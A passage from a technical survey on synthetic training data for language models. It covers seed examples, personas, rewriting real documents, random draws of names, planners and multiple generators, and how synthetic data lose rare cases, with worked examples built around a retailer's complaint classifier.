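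A classifier placed 68% of the articles from the plain prompt in North America and 0.7% in Africa, whereas the articles from prompts with attributes were spread fairly evenly over the continents. The real newspaper also leans heavily towards North America, so even sampling gives the wrong proportions, as the equal odds in Gacha Decoding do. An even spread can still suit the training of another classifier that only has to recognize topics.

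### Examples as seeds

Few-shot prompting conditions the model on a handful of examples. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used it to build a set of training instructions from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and asked it for new ones. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its word overlap with every existing instruction was below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pool grew to more than 52,000 instructions, and the developers of Alpaca, an early chat model, later reused the method.

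The filter compares only wording, so it would accept any number of complaints about late parcels if they were phrased differently enough. The researchers reported that many new instructions overlapped little with the seeds, but that overlap also measures only wording.

Self-Instruct included GPT-3's own tasks in the prompts to promote diversity, but this also feeds the generator's biases back to it. Suppose 20% of a retailer's seed complaints are about late parcels. Suppose also that the generator ignores the examples in its prompt 20% of the time and writes about a late parcel, and otherwise imitates one of the eight examples at random. If people wrote all eight, 36% of the new complaints are about late parcels. If people wrote six and the generator wrote two, the share settles at 40%. If all eight come from the generator's earlier output, the share climbs towards 100%, even without retraining.

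Human seeds constrain the generator, but any gaps in them carry over to the prompts. If none of the 175 tasks concerns ferries, no prompt will contain a ferry until the generator happens to introduce one. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes a version intended to widen coverage, which removes duplicate topics and then requests instructions for each remaining topic.

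Some kinds of under-representation are easier to correct. When GPT-3 generated exercises in spotting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so few examples contained an error. To fix this, Self-Instruct had the model list the possible labels first and then write an input for each. This guarantees that every label appears, though not at its real frequency.

### Personas taken from the web

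Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, argue that data generated from seed examples stays close to those examples, and that nobody can list every topic. Personas work with almost any request, and the web can supply an enormous number of them. To build Persona Hub, they gave a language model web texts and asked it who was likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. Given hospital guidelines on injections, for example, the model suggested a pediatric nurse.

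This method can miss people who are hardly visible on the web, such as children, beggars and film crews. To reach them, Ge and colleagues asked the model who had a close relationship with each persona it had produced, and repeated the question six times. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 personas.

The model defines each added person by their link to someone more visible. In the paper's example, it starts from the nurse and adds a child with a chronic illness who regularly receives injections. A collection built this way could contain many children but few healthy ones. Its proportions depend on what people publish and which related people the model adds, so a billion personas are not a representative sample of the world's population.

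Ge and colleagues tested whether different personas produce different texts by having models write mathematics problems for pairs of personas, always choosing the most likely token. More similar personas tended to produce more similar problems, but the problems were less similar than the personas. For pairs of personas with a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems scored between 0.6 and 0.75. They concluded that personas can keep data diverse even at a scale of a billion.

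The test gives only weak support for that conclusion. A similarity of 0.7 between two problems does not show that they need different mathematics. When given a linguist persona and a request for a geometry problem, the model wrote one about how far apart eight people would sit at a round table while discussing sociolinguistics, but the mathematics would be the same for people of any other profession. Problems also became more alike when the prompt restricted them to finance and probability, and developers who need data for one task usually have to restrict the prompt in a similar way.

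Ge and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.07 million of these problems. It scored 64.9% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 49.6% for the instruction-tuned version released by the model's developer. Ge and colleagues did not train a model on problems written without personas, so the result doesn't show how much the personas contributed.

### Short and detailed personas

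*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two collections of requests that models had written from Persona Hub descriptions with two that people had written. The synthetic requests were less varied on all five measures. For example, their compression ratios, which are higher when text is more repetitive, were 2.84 and 3.20, compared with 2.47 and 2.58 for the human requests.

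Models then answered 100 creative-writing requests without a persona, with a detailed persona, or with a short version of the same persona. One detailed persona was a PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers, and its short version was a PR manager. Each score covers one answer per request, and the persona differed from request to request. The results below are for prompts that also limited the answer to about the length of the human-written answer.

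| Measure (lower means more varied) | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: compression ratio | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 | 2.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3: repeated long phrases | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3: similarity in meaning | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: compression ratio | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: repeated long phrases | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
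| Llama 3.3 70B: similarity in meaning | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Personas made DeepSeek's wording more varied. Llama's results were mixed, since its answers became harder to compress but repeated more long phrases. Neither model's answers became more varied in meaning. The detailed personas increased variety little more than the short ones did, which agrees with the audit of racial identity described earlier, where full profiles raised variety only slightly.

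The length limit lowered the compression ratio about as much as the personas did. For DeepSeek, the limit alone lowered it from 2.36 to 2.29, and a detailed persona alone lowered it to 2.27. Some of the limit's effect may be an artifact of text length.

Kambhatla and colleagues also compared DeepSeek's answers when it was given short persona descriptions with its answers when it was given detailed ones. The longer the request, the more alike the two sets of answers tended to be (correlation 0.36). The researchers infer that detailed instructions override the persona. If so, the retailer faces a trade-off, because everything the engineer adds to make the complaints realistic reduces the persona's effect on them.

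### When the model fills in the person

Other researchers want detail to make simulated people resemble real ones. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) calls it a central assumption of such work that richer descriptions improve simulations. *DeepPersona* (2025), which describes a system for generating very detailed personas, reports some support for this assumption. On a standard personality test, its simulated citizens deviated 17% less from real data than other model-simulated citizens did.

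Adding detail to a persona can also do harm if the model invents the detail. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) compares four types of persona, each with more of its description written by a model than the last. In simulated US elections, personas made only from census data came closest to the real votes. With free-form personas, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election, although they lost the real one.

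A census record gives a person's age, sex and occupation but omits most of what decides a vote, so the model fills in the rest. Suppose that half the voters in a state care strongly about the environment. Of these, 70% vote Democratic, compared with 30% of the others, so the state splits evenly. If the model makes 90% of its personas care about the environment, the simulated Democratic share becomes 66%. The error comes from the concerns the model added, even if every census field is right and the model predicts each persona's vote perfectly. Since a party needs only a majority to win a state, a similar error in every state can make one party win them all in a simulation of a close election.

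DeepPersona's result is consistent with this. Added details help if they occur about as often as in the real population and do harm if they are skewed in one direction.

### Real frequencies and invented ones

Developers can take at least part of a persona from statistics. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* contains 6 million personas aligned with US census and labor statistics, with more than 560 occupations and 970,000 different full names. *NeMo Data Designer* contrasts this approach with Persona Hub's, which starts from web text. Drawing names from frequency tables would prevent a model from giving 100 software developers the same name, such as Marcus Chen.

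How often traits occur together also matters. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a program that samples age, education, occupation, income and other traits from their joint distribution in census data, so that their combinations match those of real people. A language model then writes the rest of the description, which could introduce the kind of skew seen in the simulated elections.

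*MatrAIx* (2026) introduced 8.3 billion persona records with 1,290 attributes each. It drew them from distributions based on published sources, with rules for which attributes fit together. Just 20 yes-or-no attributes allow more than a million combinations, so no table of real frequencies could cover all 1,290 jointly, and most of the links between attributes have to come from rules and assumptions.

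Another option is to extract personas from what real people have written. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), the model writes a persona from a user's posts, or returns nothing if they don't support a good description. A second prompt then checks whether the posts support the persona. *Synthia* (2025) also builds personas from social media, and reports that they match the population's opinions more faithfully. Both methods leave out people who don't post.

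All of these methods require a developer to decide which population the personas should represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that the studies often left this unclear. Census age shares would be wrong for the retailer if its customers are older than the general population, or if older customers complain more often.

Accurate personas also fix only the choice of conditions in the prompt. In a controlled test of 400 trials, the agents in *MatrAIx* showed an assigned behavior, or correctly withheld it, 91.5% of the time. The test covered only assigned behavior, and a complaint contains much that no persona specifies.

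### Real answers in the prompt

*Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, July 2026) compared prompts against closely matched human data. The human data came from 173 students at a university in the southeastern United States, who wrote down their associations with five American cities and completed sentences about good and bad trips there. Six models did the same tasks at five temperatures, producing 173 responses for each city and setting.

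Every prompt described a college student from the Southeast, and only the student's gender varied, so two personas represented 173 people. The basic prompt gave only the task, and each later prompt added instructions to the one before. The table shows the average change from the basic prompt. Entropy is measured in bits, so one extra bit doubles the effective number of words.

| Added to the basic prompt | Words per answer | Entropy of the words |
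|---|---|---|
| Be creative and consider the city's attractions, sights and events | +18.2 | +1.00 |
| Also sample from the full distribution, as in verbalized sampling | +12.9 | +1.04 |
| Also 10 real answers | +1.6 | +0.81 |
| Also 50 real answers | +2.5 | +0.87 |

Asking for creativity doubled the effective number of words, but it also made the answers much longer, which raises entropy by itself. The students' answers were among the shortest. With real answers in the prompt, the models kept most of the gain in entropy while writing only slightly more than they did with the basic prompt. Going from 10 real answers to 50 made little difference to entropy or length. It could matter more for rare associations, because one that only one student in 173 mentioned has a 6% chance of being among 10 answers drawn at random and a 29% chance with 50.

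France and Albinsson then examined the content of the word associations. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 1.8, with the instruction to sample from the full distribution, because its variety scores were closest to the students'. The model's broad subjects overlapped with the students', but some of its variety came from compound adjectives such as "gumbo-scented", "wallet-emptying" and "bachelorette-packed". Each one counts as a new word and raises the entropy, though the students had already called these cities expensive in plainer language. France and Albinsson may have encouraged this style by asking the models for descriptive adjectives or short phrases, whereas the students could also give images and feelings.

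Gemini also emphasized different subjects from the students. Casinos were prominent in two of the nine topics that a statistical model found in the students' answers. Gemini mentioned casinos too rarely for them to form a topic, and wrote more about hot chicken and bachelorette parties in Nashville. Its answers matched the students' in entropy but not in how often they mentioned each subject, and France and Albinsson warn against using such data to estimate how common a belief is. They did not repeat this analysis for the prompts that contained real answers, so it is unknown whether including ten students' answers would have made Gemini mention casinos more often.

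## Bringing variety from outside the model

A persona or a handful of examples determines only part of a text. A developer can go further by taking the subject of each text from a real corpus, an external list or a separate sampling program, and using the model only to write the text. The dataset can then cover real subjects in their real proportions. The model still fills in any details the outside source doesn't specify.

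### Rewriting real documents

Starting from a real document leaves the model the least to decide. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) proposed rewriting unusable data to make it fit for training, for instance by removing private details or insults. The model rewrites each real text to meet the requirement, changing as little else as possible.

In one test, researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro remove the toxic content from 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board and, separately, write 100,000 conversations from scratch. In samples of 10,000, the average overlap in two-word sequences between pairs of texts was 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten versions and 0.012 for the conversations written from scratch. A map of the embeddings showed several dense clusters among the conversations written from scratch, but none in the other two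 sets.

The fairest comparison is between the originals and the rewritten versions, because they cover the same subjects. The conversations generated from scratch came from a generic prompt, so the test doesn't show how much better rewriting is than using a carefully varied prompt. An average also doesn't show whether rare subjects were preserved.

The rewritten messages also kept some human style. After the researchers fine-tuned a small Gemini model on them, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to recognize 31% of the small model's replies as machine-written, compared with 4% before. Rewriting a dataset can take up to about a third as much computation as training a model on it, though small models can do some of the rewriting.

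Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, applied rewriting to web pages on a much larger scale. Llama 3.3 70B identified each page's purpose, then wrote an improved version. About 82% of the rewritten pages they kept came from originals that a quality filter would have discarded, so rewriting can recover some of what filters remove. In samples of equal length, the original pages contained the largest number of distinct two-word sequences, followed closely by the rewritten ones. But when a page was very short, or a jumble such as a product listing, the model tended to invent more of the content, and mode collapse can return in those invented details.

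*FineInstructions* (2026) turns real users' questions into templates and fits them to real documents. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the resulting instructions. However, about half of the instructions use templates from one collection of questions, so any slant in that collection carries over to those instructions.

### What rewriting still flattens

Rewriting preserves subjects better than wording. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) sorted 500 texts into eight groups by meaning and found that 99.2% of the group assignments stayed the same after rewriting. Eight groups are too few to detect small changes in subject, such as a complaint about a ferry becoming one about a train. The output of an untuned rewriter lacked the long tail of high-perplexity text found in the originals. Training the rewriter reduced this gap but did not close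 it.

The requested format can also narrow the text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had a small model turn web pages into mathematics problems, question-and-answer lists, tables and tutorials. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that prose made up 84% of the lines in the originals but 29% to 69% in the rewritten versions.

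Some models also begin many texts the same way. Of 10,000 mathematics texts by Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the heading "Problem:". A shared heading is harmless, but in a separate sample of 1,000, 115 of Qwen's texts began with the same introduction. The most common opening from another small model, SmolLM2, appeared three times. SmolLM2's texts were better training data, although only 68% had complete solutions. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the texts, but SmolLM2's developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks, which may have helped in other ways. Both their team and Nguyen's got their best results by mixing original text back in.

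Dialect and personal style are harder to keep. When Claude Sonnet revised personal narratives in *Voice Under Revision* (2026), the texts became more alike on 78% of 58 style features, with a median reduction in variation of 26%. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined varieties of English from around the world and found that standard prompts led to the loss of 10.26% of cultural markers. The loss was 71.5% for pragmatic markers, such as politeness markers, and 37.1% for vocabulary. The overall figure is lower than both, so it can't be an average of these two alone, and the percentages may not be directly comparable. Telling the model to preserve the markers reduced the loss by 29% without loss of meaning.

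To anonymize real complaints, the retailer's engineer should therefore ask the model to replace only the names and addresses. A request to "improve" a complaint could lead the model to correct the three words in capitals.

### Lists and random draws

A list is useful when there are too few real documents to rewrite. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), a program draws a genre from a curated list and words from a pool of 10,000, and GPT-OSS 120B writes a text that fits them. The generator can't favor one genre, but the pool leaves out rare words because it holds the most frequent words in a web corpus. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) puts randomly generated words or sentences in front of the prompt. This increases the number of different answers, but the developer can't control which rare answers appear.

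A program outside the model can also make the choice when the model supplies the options. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this with 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Each story had to include five given pictograms in order. If cᵢ characters have name i and there are N named characters in all, the probability that two characters picked at random share a name is

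Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With an ordinary prompt it averaged 7.3%, as if about 14 names were equally common. The researchers' method has three steps:

1. The model writes the story with placeholders instead of names.
2. In a second call, the model proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each set, as in verbalized sampling.
3. A program picks one set and puts the names into the story.

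When the program drew a set according to the stated probabilities, name concentration fell by 89%. Adding a tracker brought the reduction to 95%. The tracker scores each name by its share of the characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is larger. In the strictest version, the program takes the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%.

| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | Real first names, English | Real first names, German |
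|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.3% | 52.2% | 42.7% |
| Ban on the model's 20 favorite names | 1.6% | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Placeholders and a random draw | 0.8% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| The same, with the strictest tracker | 0.4% | 43.7% | 41.9% |

The last two columns give the share of characters whose first name appears in a civil register. Banning the favorites pushed the models towards invented names, and new favorites emerged, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories. The tracker prevents new favorites because it also penalizes names that become common during the run. Without it, Qwen 3.5 9B named between 9% and 12% of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories.

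The names still came from the models, and their frequencies were not realistic. In three of the four languages, none of the five most common generated names was among the register's top five. The strictest tracker also makes names repeat less often than they do in human fiction. Mozo Quesada and colleagues used the registers only as a check, but a developer could draw names from one at their real frequencies. Doing so would also avoid the second call, which helped raise token use to 3.3 times that of the ordinary prompt.

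The plots stayed similar, as expected, since the program picks the names after the model finishes the story. Removing the pictograms had a larger effect. Average similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312, and the share of near-duplicates rose from 38% to 71%. To vary the plots, a developer therefore has to randomly choose something that shapes the plot before the model starts writing.

For content on this scale, developers often arrange categories in a tree. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) warns that each expansion of the tree can miss branches. If the list at every level covers 90% of real cases, three levels cover only 73%. The system it describes generates several proposals at each step to catch edge cases, but a tree written by a model may still omit the same cases as the generator. *CircuitSynth* (2026) adds that trees work poorly when categories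 overlap, as when a parcel is both late and damaged. It replaces the tree with a probabilistic model that allows overlaps.

### A trained sampler for the plan

When the order of events matters, there are too many possible sequences to list. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) trained a separate network to plan conversations. They used two collections of real dialogues, one of mathematics tutoring and one of emotional support, in which each turn is labelled by the kind of move it makes, such as asking a question or offering encouragement. The network produces a sequence of speakers and moves, and a language model then writes the words.

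The planner is a generative flow network. Reinforcement learning looks for the plans with the highest reward, whereas a flow network learns to produce each plan x with a probability proportional to its reward R(x):

P(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z = Σₓ R(x)

If three plans have rewards of 5, 3 and 2, pure reward maximization always picks the first, while a perfectly trained flow network picks them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible plans, so the network learns an estimate of Z along with the probabilities. Training reduces

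(log Z + log P(x) − log R(x))²

which is zero for every plan only when the probabilities match the rewards.

The planner reproduces the proportions of real conversations only if the reward reflects them. Asthana and colleagues based their reward on how closely a plan's overall statistics match those of real conversations, and on how often each move follows the previous one. They compared the flow network with reinforcement learning on the same reward, and with a language model that wrote whole conversations from examples and a scenario. The scores below measure how fully the generated conversations cover the range of real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

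| Source of the plan | Tutoring, GPT-5.6 Terra | Tutoring, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Support, GPT-5.6 Terra | Support, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (language model alone) | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Flow network | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Real conversations | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The gain is large for tutoring, and it carried over to a practical test in which classifiers trained on synthetic conversations predicted whether a real student's confusion had been resolved. With GPT-5.6 Terra writing the words, classifiers trained on the flow network's data had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the language model's data and 0.79 for real data. The result is weaker for emotional support, where Gemini alone covered nearly as much of the real range as the flow network did, and more of Gemini's conversations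 resembled real ones.

These scores rely partly on the planned moves, and the researchers did not test whether the written conversations followed the plans. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote new words for move sequences copied from real conversations, produced more realistic results. A classifier that ignored surface features such as message length could hardly tell this method's tutoring conversations from real ones, but it easily identified the flow network's. Copying real plans adds no new ones, though, and the researchers consider it close to plagiarism.

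The retailer could use either method for the customer who thanks the company for a refund before mentioning a problem with it. A planner can produce this unusual order of moves as often as it occurs in real conversations, but somebody has to define the moves first, and the planner also learns any bias in those conversations.

### Several generators in place of one

Using several models is simpler still, since each brings its own habits. Suppose K models contribute equally to a large dataset, w is the average similarity between texts from the same model, and c is the average similarity between texts from different models. The average similarity of the whole dataset is

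w/K + c(1 − 1/K)

Adding models lowers the average if c is below w, but never to less than c. In Davey and colleagues' multilingual comparison, w was 0.857 and c was 0.750. At those values, the average would be 0.80 with two models, 0.77 with five and 0.76 with 15, all well above the average for people's answers.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found the same pattern of diminishing returns. They generated comments on nearly 7,500 YouTube videos with 35 models from nine providers and compared them with over 2 million human comments. They varied the number of models writing the comments on a video from one up to about 15. In some versions, each request also specified an aspect of the discussion, such as technical comparisons or jokes, that they had extracted from the human comments.

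Both changes increased variety. For variety in meaning and wording, one model with aspects did about as well as many models with aspects, and better than many models without them. For humor, emotion, sarcasm and similar qualities, many models without aspects produced the widest range, but including aspects in the prompts brought the proportions of these qualities closer to those in human comments. Human comments were more varied than any generated set on all these measures. Changing a single model's sampling settings barely increased variety.

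Models from the same provider were more alike than models from different providers, so a developer gains more variety by adding a model from a second provider than by adding another from the first. The generated sets also lost variety faster than the human sets as they grew. A few dozen generated comments could therefore look as varied as human comments even if several hundred would not, which matters to a retailer that needs 10,000.

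Pooling output from several models recovers rare cases only if the models miss different ones. If one model in ten writes about ferries in 1% of its complaints and the other nine never do, ferries make up 0.1% of the pooled data. If none of the ten writes about ferries, pooling doesn't add any. Tests with one right answer give indirect evidence that models share some gaps but not others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so pooling only the best models may reduce the benefit.

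The vote also shows how a developer can lose a pool's variety. A filter that keeps only complaints that most of the models rate as typical would discard the ferry complaints that one model contributed. Even without such a filter, pooling may not fix a narrow vocabulary, because *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that vocabulary grew more slowly in synthetic text than in human text, whichever model wrote it.

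### A procedure for rare cases that somebody can name

The retailer's engineer can combine these methods to generate the 50 rare kinds of complaint that the staff listed:

1. **List the cases.** The engineer adds kinds found by reading real mail, and records rare styles and customer groups on separate lists.
2. **Set target frequencies.** Staff label a random sample of 5,000 real complaints. A kind that appears five times has an estimated share of 0.1%, or 10 complaints in a dataset of 10,000.
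3. **Generate for each case.** A program draws the kind of complaint, the style and the customer, using real combinations where the sample shows a link. Each prompt includes a different real example if there is one, and two or three models from different providers share the writing.
4. **Check coverage.** Someone who can't see the prompts labels the results. The engineer counts how many complaints of each kind arrived, before and after filtering, and reads each group for repeated stories.
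5. **Check realism.** Staff try to tell generated complaints from real ones that the engineer kept out of the prompts. With 40 complaints, half of them real, people who are only guessing will get 26 or more right about 4% of the time.

The targets for rare kinds are rough, since five appearances in 5,000 are compatible with a true share from about 0.03% to 0.23%. Ten examples may be too few for a student model to learn from. The engineer could generate 100 and give each a tenth of the usual weight in training, which keeps the overall proportions while showing the student more variations. The realism check is weakest for the rarest kinds, since the retailer may have only one or two real examples to compare against.

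People who write scenarios by hand can't include cases they don't know exist. Asthana and colleagues make this objection, though their own planner can only use moves that somebody has defined. The engineer can at least estimate how much is missing. In a random sample, the share of items whose kind appears exactly once approximates the probability that the next item will be of an unseen kind (the Good–Turing estimate). If 150 of the 5,000 labelled complaints are the only ones of their kind, about 3% of future complaints will be of kinds that the sample doesn't contain. The estimate doesn't identify those kinds, so the staff have to keep reading new mail and adding to the list.

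## What a model trained once on synthetic data loses

If the retailer's synthetic data contain no complaints about closed bank accounts, the student model can recognize one only by its similarity to other complaints. The simplest theory of the resulting error ignores similarity. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a student that memorizes its training data. It answers a question correctly if that question appeared there and wrongly otherwise, so its error on real data is the total probability of the questions missing from its training data.

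### When more synthetic data stop helping

Suppose real items follow Zipf's law with exponent s. A student trained on T real examples has usually met every item down to about rank T^(1/s), and the items beyond any rank r have a total probability of roughly r^(−(s−1)). Its error is therefore about T^(−(s−1)/s). If a generator wrote the examples and never goes beyond rank k, the student misses everything past that rank as well, and the error is about

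T^(−(s−1)/s) + k^(−(s−1))

More synthetic examples shrink the first term but not the second. For s = 1.5 and k = 10,000, roughly the cutoff for a generator trained on a million examples, the two terms are equal at T = k^s = 1,000,000, where each is 1%. Beyond that point, more examples barely reduce the error. The formula ignores constant factors, and a more exact calculation gives a final error of 0.77%, the share of real cases beyond rank 10,000.

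If the generator narrows the tail instead of cutting it off, its output has a larger Zipf exponent s′. The error then keeps falling as the number of training examples T grows, but only as T^(−(s−1)/s′). (The paper describes s′ as the smaller exponent, but a smaller one would make the error fall faster.) At s = 1.5, a student needs 1,000 times as many real examples to cut its error to a tenth. If the examples come from a generator at temperature 0.7, which raises the exponent to 2.14, the student needs about 19,000 times as many.

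### Adding some real data

The table shows the memorizing student's error for s = 1.5 and k = 10,000. In the last column, 1% of the examples are real.

| Training examples | All real | All synthetic | 1% real, 99% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 million | 0.44% | 0.77% | 0.76% |
| 100 million | 0.20% | 0.77% | 0.70% |
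| 1 billion | 0.09% | 0.77% | 0.44% |

With 1% real data, the error stays near 0.77% until the dataset reaches about 100 million examples, then falls again. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that such a plateau ends for any real share π above zero, after about k^s/π examples. A dataset of that size includes k^s real examples, enough for items beyond rank k to start appearing. From then on, the student's error is about (πT)^(−(s−1)/s), as if it had trained on the real examples alone. In the last row, the billion examples include 10 million real ones, and training on them gives an error of 0.44%, which matches the error from training on 10 million real examples alone.

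The theory also shows why synthetic data can be useful. A developer with only 10,000 real examples gets an error of 4.4%. Adding 990,000 synthetic examples reduces it to 1.0%, because they cover the common and moderately rare items that the small real sample missed.

Another option is to collect real data only from the tail. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that this restores normal progress if the new data begin almost exactly where the generator stops. If they begin at some multiple of k, the error levels off again. The paper calls such data worthless, which is too harsh as practical advice. In the example, real data from rank 20,000 onwards would leave only the items between ranks 10,000 and 20,000 missing and cut the final error from 0.77% to 0.22%. Still, the retailer's engineer should first collect the kinds of complaint that are just too rare for the generator to produce, since each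 is more common than the rarest kinds.

### What the theory assumes

The memorizing student has unlimited memory, needs only one example of each item and never generalizes. Its synthetic examples are always correct. Real students differ in all these respects, and some of the differences make results worse than the theory predicts while others make them better. A student that needs many examples of each item will start to improve on the tail later than the formula predicts. One that generalizes may handle some rare complaints without having seen any. A generator's mistakes can do harm that the theory leaves out. When Dohmatob and colleagues limited the student's memory, the error gained a third term, which more data cannot remove.

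The theorem on mixing also requires every question to have a single right answer, which many tasks lack, including predicting the next word of a text. In those tasks the student has to learn how often each answer occurs, and it learns the frequencies in the mixture. If 1% of the data is real, an item beyond rank k appears at a hundredth of its real frequency, however large the dataset grows. The error therefore cannot fall below a limit set by the distance between the mixture and the real data, although a weaker form of the pause and recovery remains.

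The retailer's classifier is closer to the first case, since a message either is a complaint or isn't. A model trained to write complaints would be an example of the second.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, tested the predicted pause on photographs in 100 categories. They made the frequency of the i-th most common category proportional to i⁻². For synthetic data, they used distorted photographs from only the 70 most common categories. Real photographs made up 6.25% of the mixture. The formulas put the start of the pause at 70² = 4,900 images and its end at 78,400. As the dataset grew, the network quickly learned the common categories, then progress slowed, and finally accuracy on the rare ones rose. The researchers chose the cutoff, so the test supports the reasoning about a known cutoff but doesn't show where a language model's tail ends.

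### How an average hides the tail

In that experiment, the 30 rare categories would make up 0.26% of real images. If the test images had followed the same frequencies, a network that misclassified every image from those categories could still have scored 99.7%. Wang and colleagues instead gave all 100 categories equal weight in the test, so the same failure would have lowered the score by 30 points.

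Average accuracy can even rise while accuracy on rare cases falls sharply. Suppose rare kinds make up 10% of the retailer's complaints. Training on a new synthetic dataset raises the classifier's accuracy on common kinds from 85% to 92% but lowers its accuracy on rare kinds from 60% to 30%. Overall accuracy still rises from 82.5% to 85.8%, so a manager who sees only that figure will approve the change.

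Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common evaluation practices hide failures of this kind. In the research they survey, open models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in one set of patient records, even when the prompt described the relevant symptoms. Models also failed on reasoning problems in African American English that they could solve in standard English. Neither result shows that synthetic data caused the failure, since any training data can contain too few rare cases.

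Few experiments with synthetic training data report a student model's accuracy separately for rare and common cases. The clearest evidence on how a student handles rare examples comes from a dataset in which some kinds of example were naturally rare. In *Overcoming the Generalization Limits of SLM Finetuning for Shape-Based Extraction*, Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to extract ten kinds of fact about people from the introductions of Wikipedia articles. Some kinds, such as the year of birth, were very common. Aliases were the rarest, with 14 examples in a training set of 1,200.

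The table gives F1 scores on two test sets, one with only common kinds of fact and one where every article includes at least one rare kind. The micro score weights each kind of fact roughly by how often it occurs, while the macro score weights all kinds equally.

| Training data | Common facts, micro | Rare facts, micro | Rare facts, macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 articles | 91.7 | 76.9 | 59.2 |
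| 12,000 articles | 91.9 | 86.1 | 77.3 |
| 12,000 articles, plus aliases from templates | 91.7 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| 3,472 articles, with at least 1,000 examples of each kind | 79.1 | 85.7 | 89.2 |

Ten times as much data hardly changed the score on common facts but raised the macro score on rare ones by 18 points. The balanced set raised it by another 12 points with less than a third as many articles, but lowered the score on common facts. Part of that drop came from errors in the answer key. When Ringwald and colleagues checked the models' apparent mistakes on a random sample of articles by hand, many were true facts missing from the key. With a corrected key, the balanced set had the best micro score on that sample, 79.9 compared with 72.5 for the 12,000 articles.

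The alias results show that counting examples is not enough to judge a training set. The researchers took 156 articles that mentioned an alias and used a program to replace the details with those of other people. One version of the resulting training set contained 1,387 aliases, close to the 1,398 in a different set built from real articles. On the random sample, the model could extract aliases after training on the real articles but not after training on the templated ones. The researchers attribute this to inconsistencies in the altered text and repeated use of the same people. The retailer could have the same problem if its generator wrote 1,000 complaints about ferries by varying one story.

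### Synthetic data that help with rare cases

Synthetic data can improve a model's performance on rare cases when something other than the generator decides what the data contain. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, had language models write patient histories from a database that lists the symptoms of rare diseases. They compared a 14-billion-parameter model trained on real case reports with one trained on both the reports and the synthetic histories. Each model suggested up to five diagnoses, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

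The synthetic histories raised accuracy most in the group of diseases with the least real data, by 7.3 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 7.3 points for diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding the synthetic histories to the real reports increased the share of these diseases covered from 3.5% to 32.8%.

A model trained only on synthetic histories scored 39.1%, slightly above the 37.6% for one trained only on real reports. The full collection has about twice as many synthetic cases as real ones, which may explain the difference. Accuracy kept improving, though slowly, as the number of synthetic histories per disease increased from one to 30. The fitted curve implies that this increase raised accuracy by about a third.

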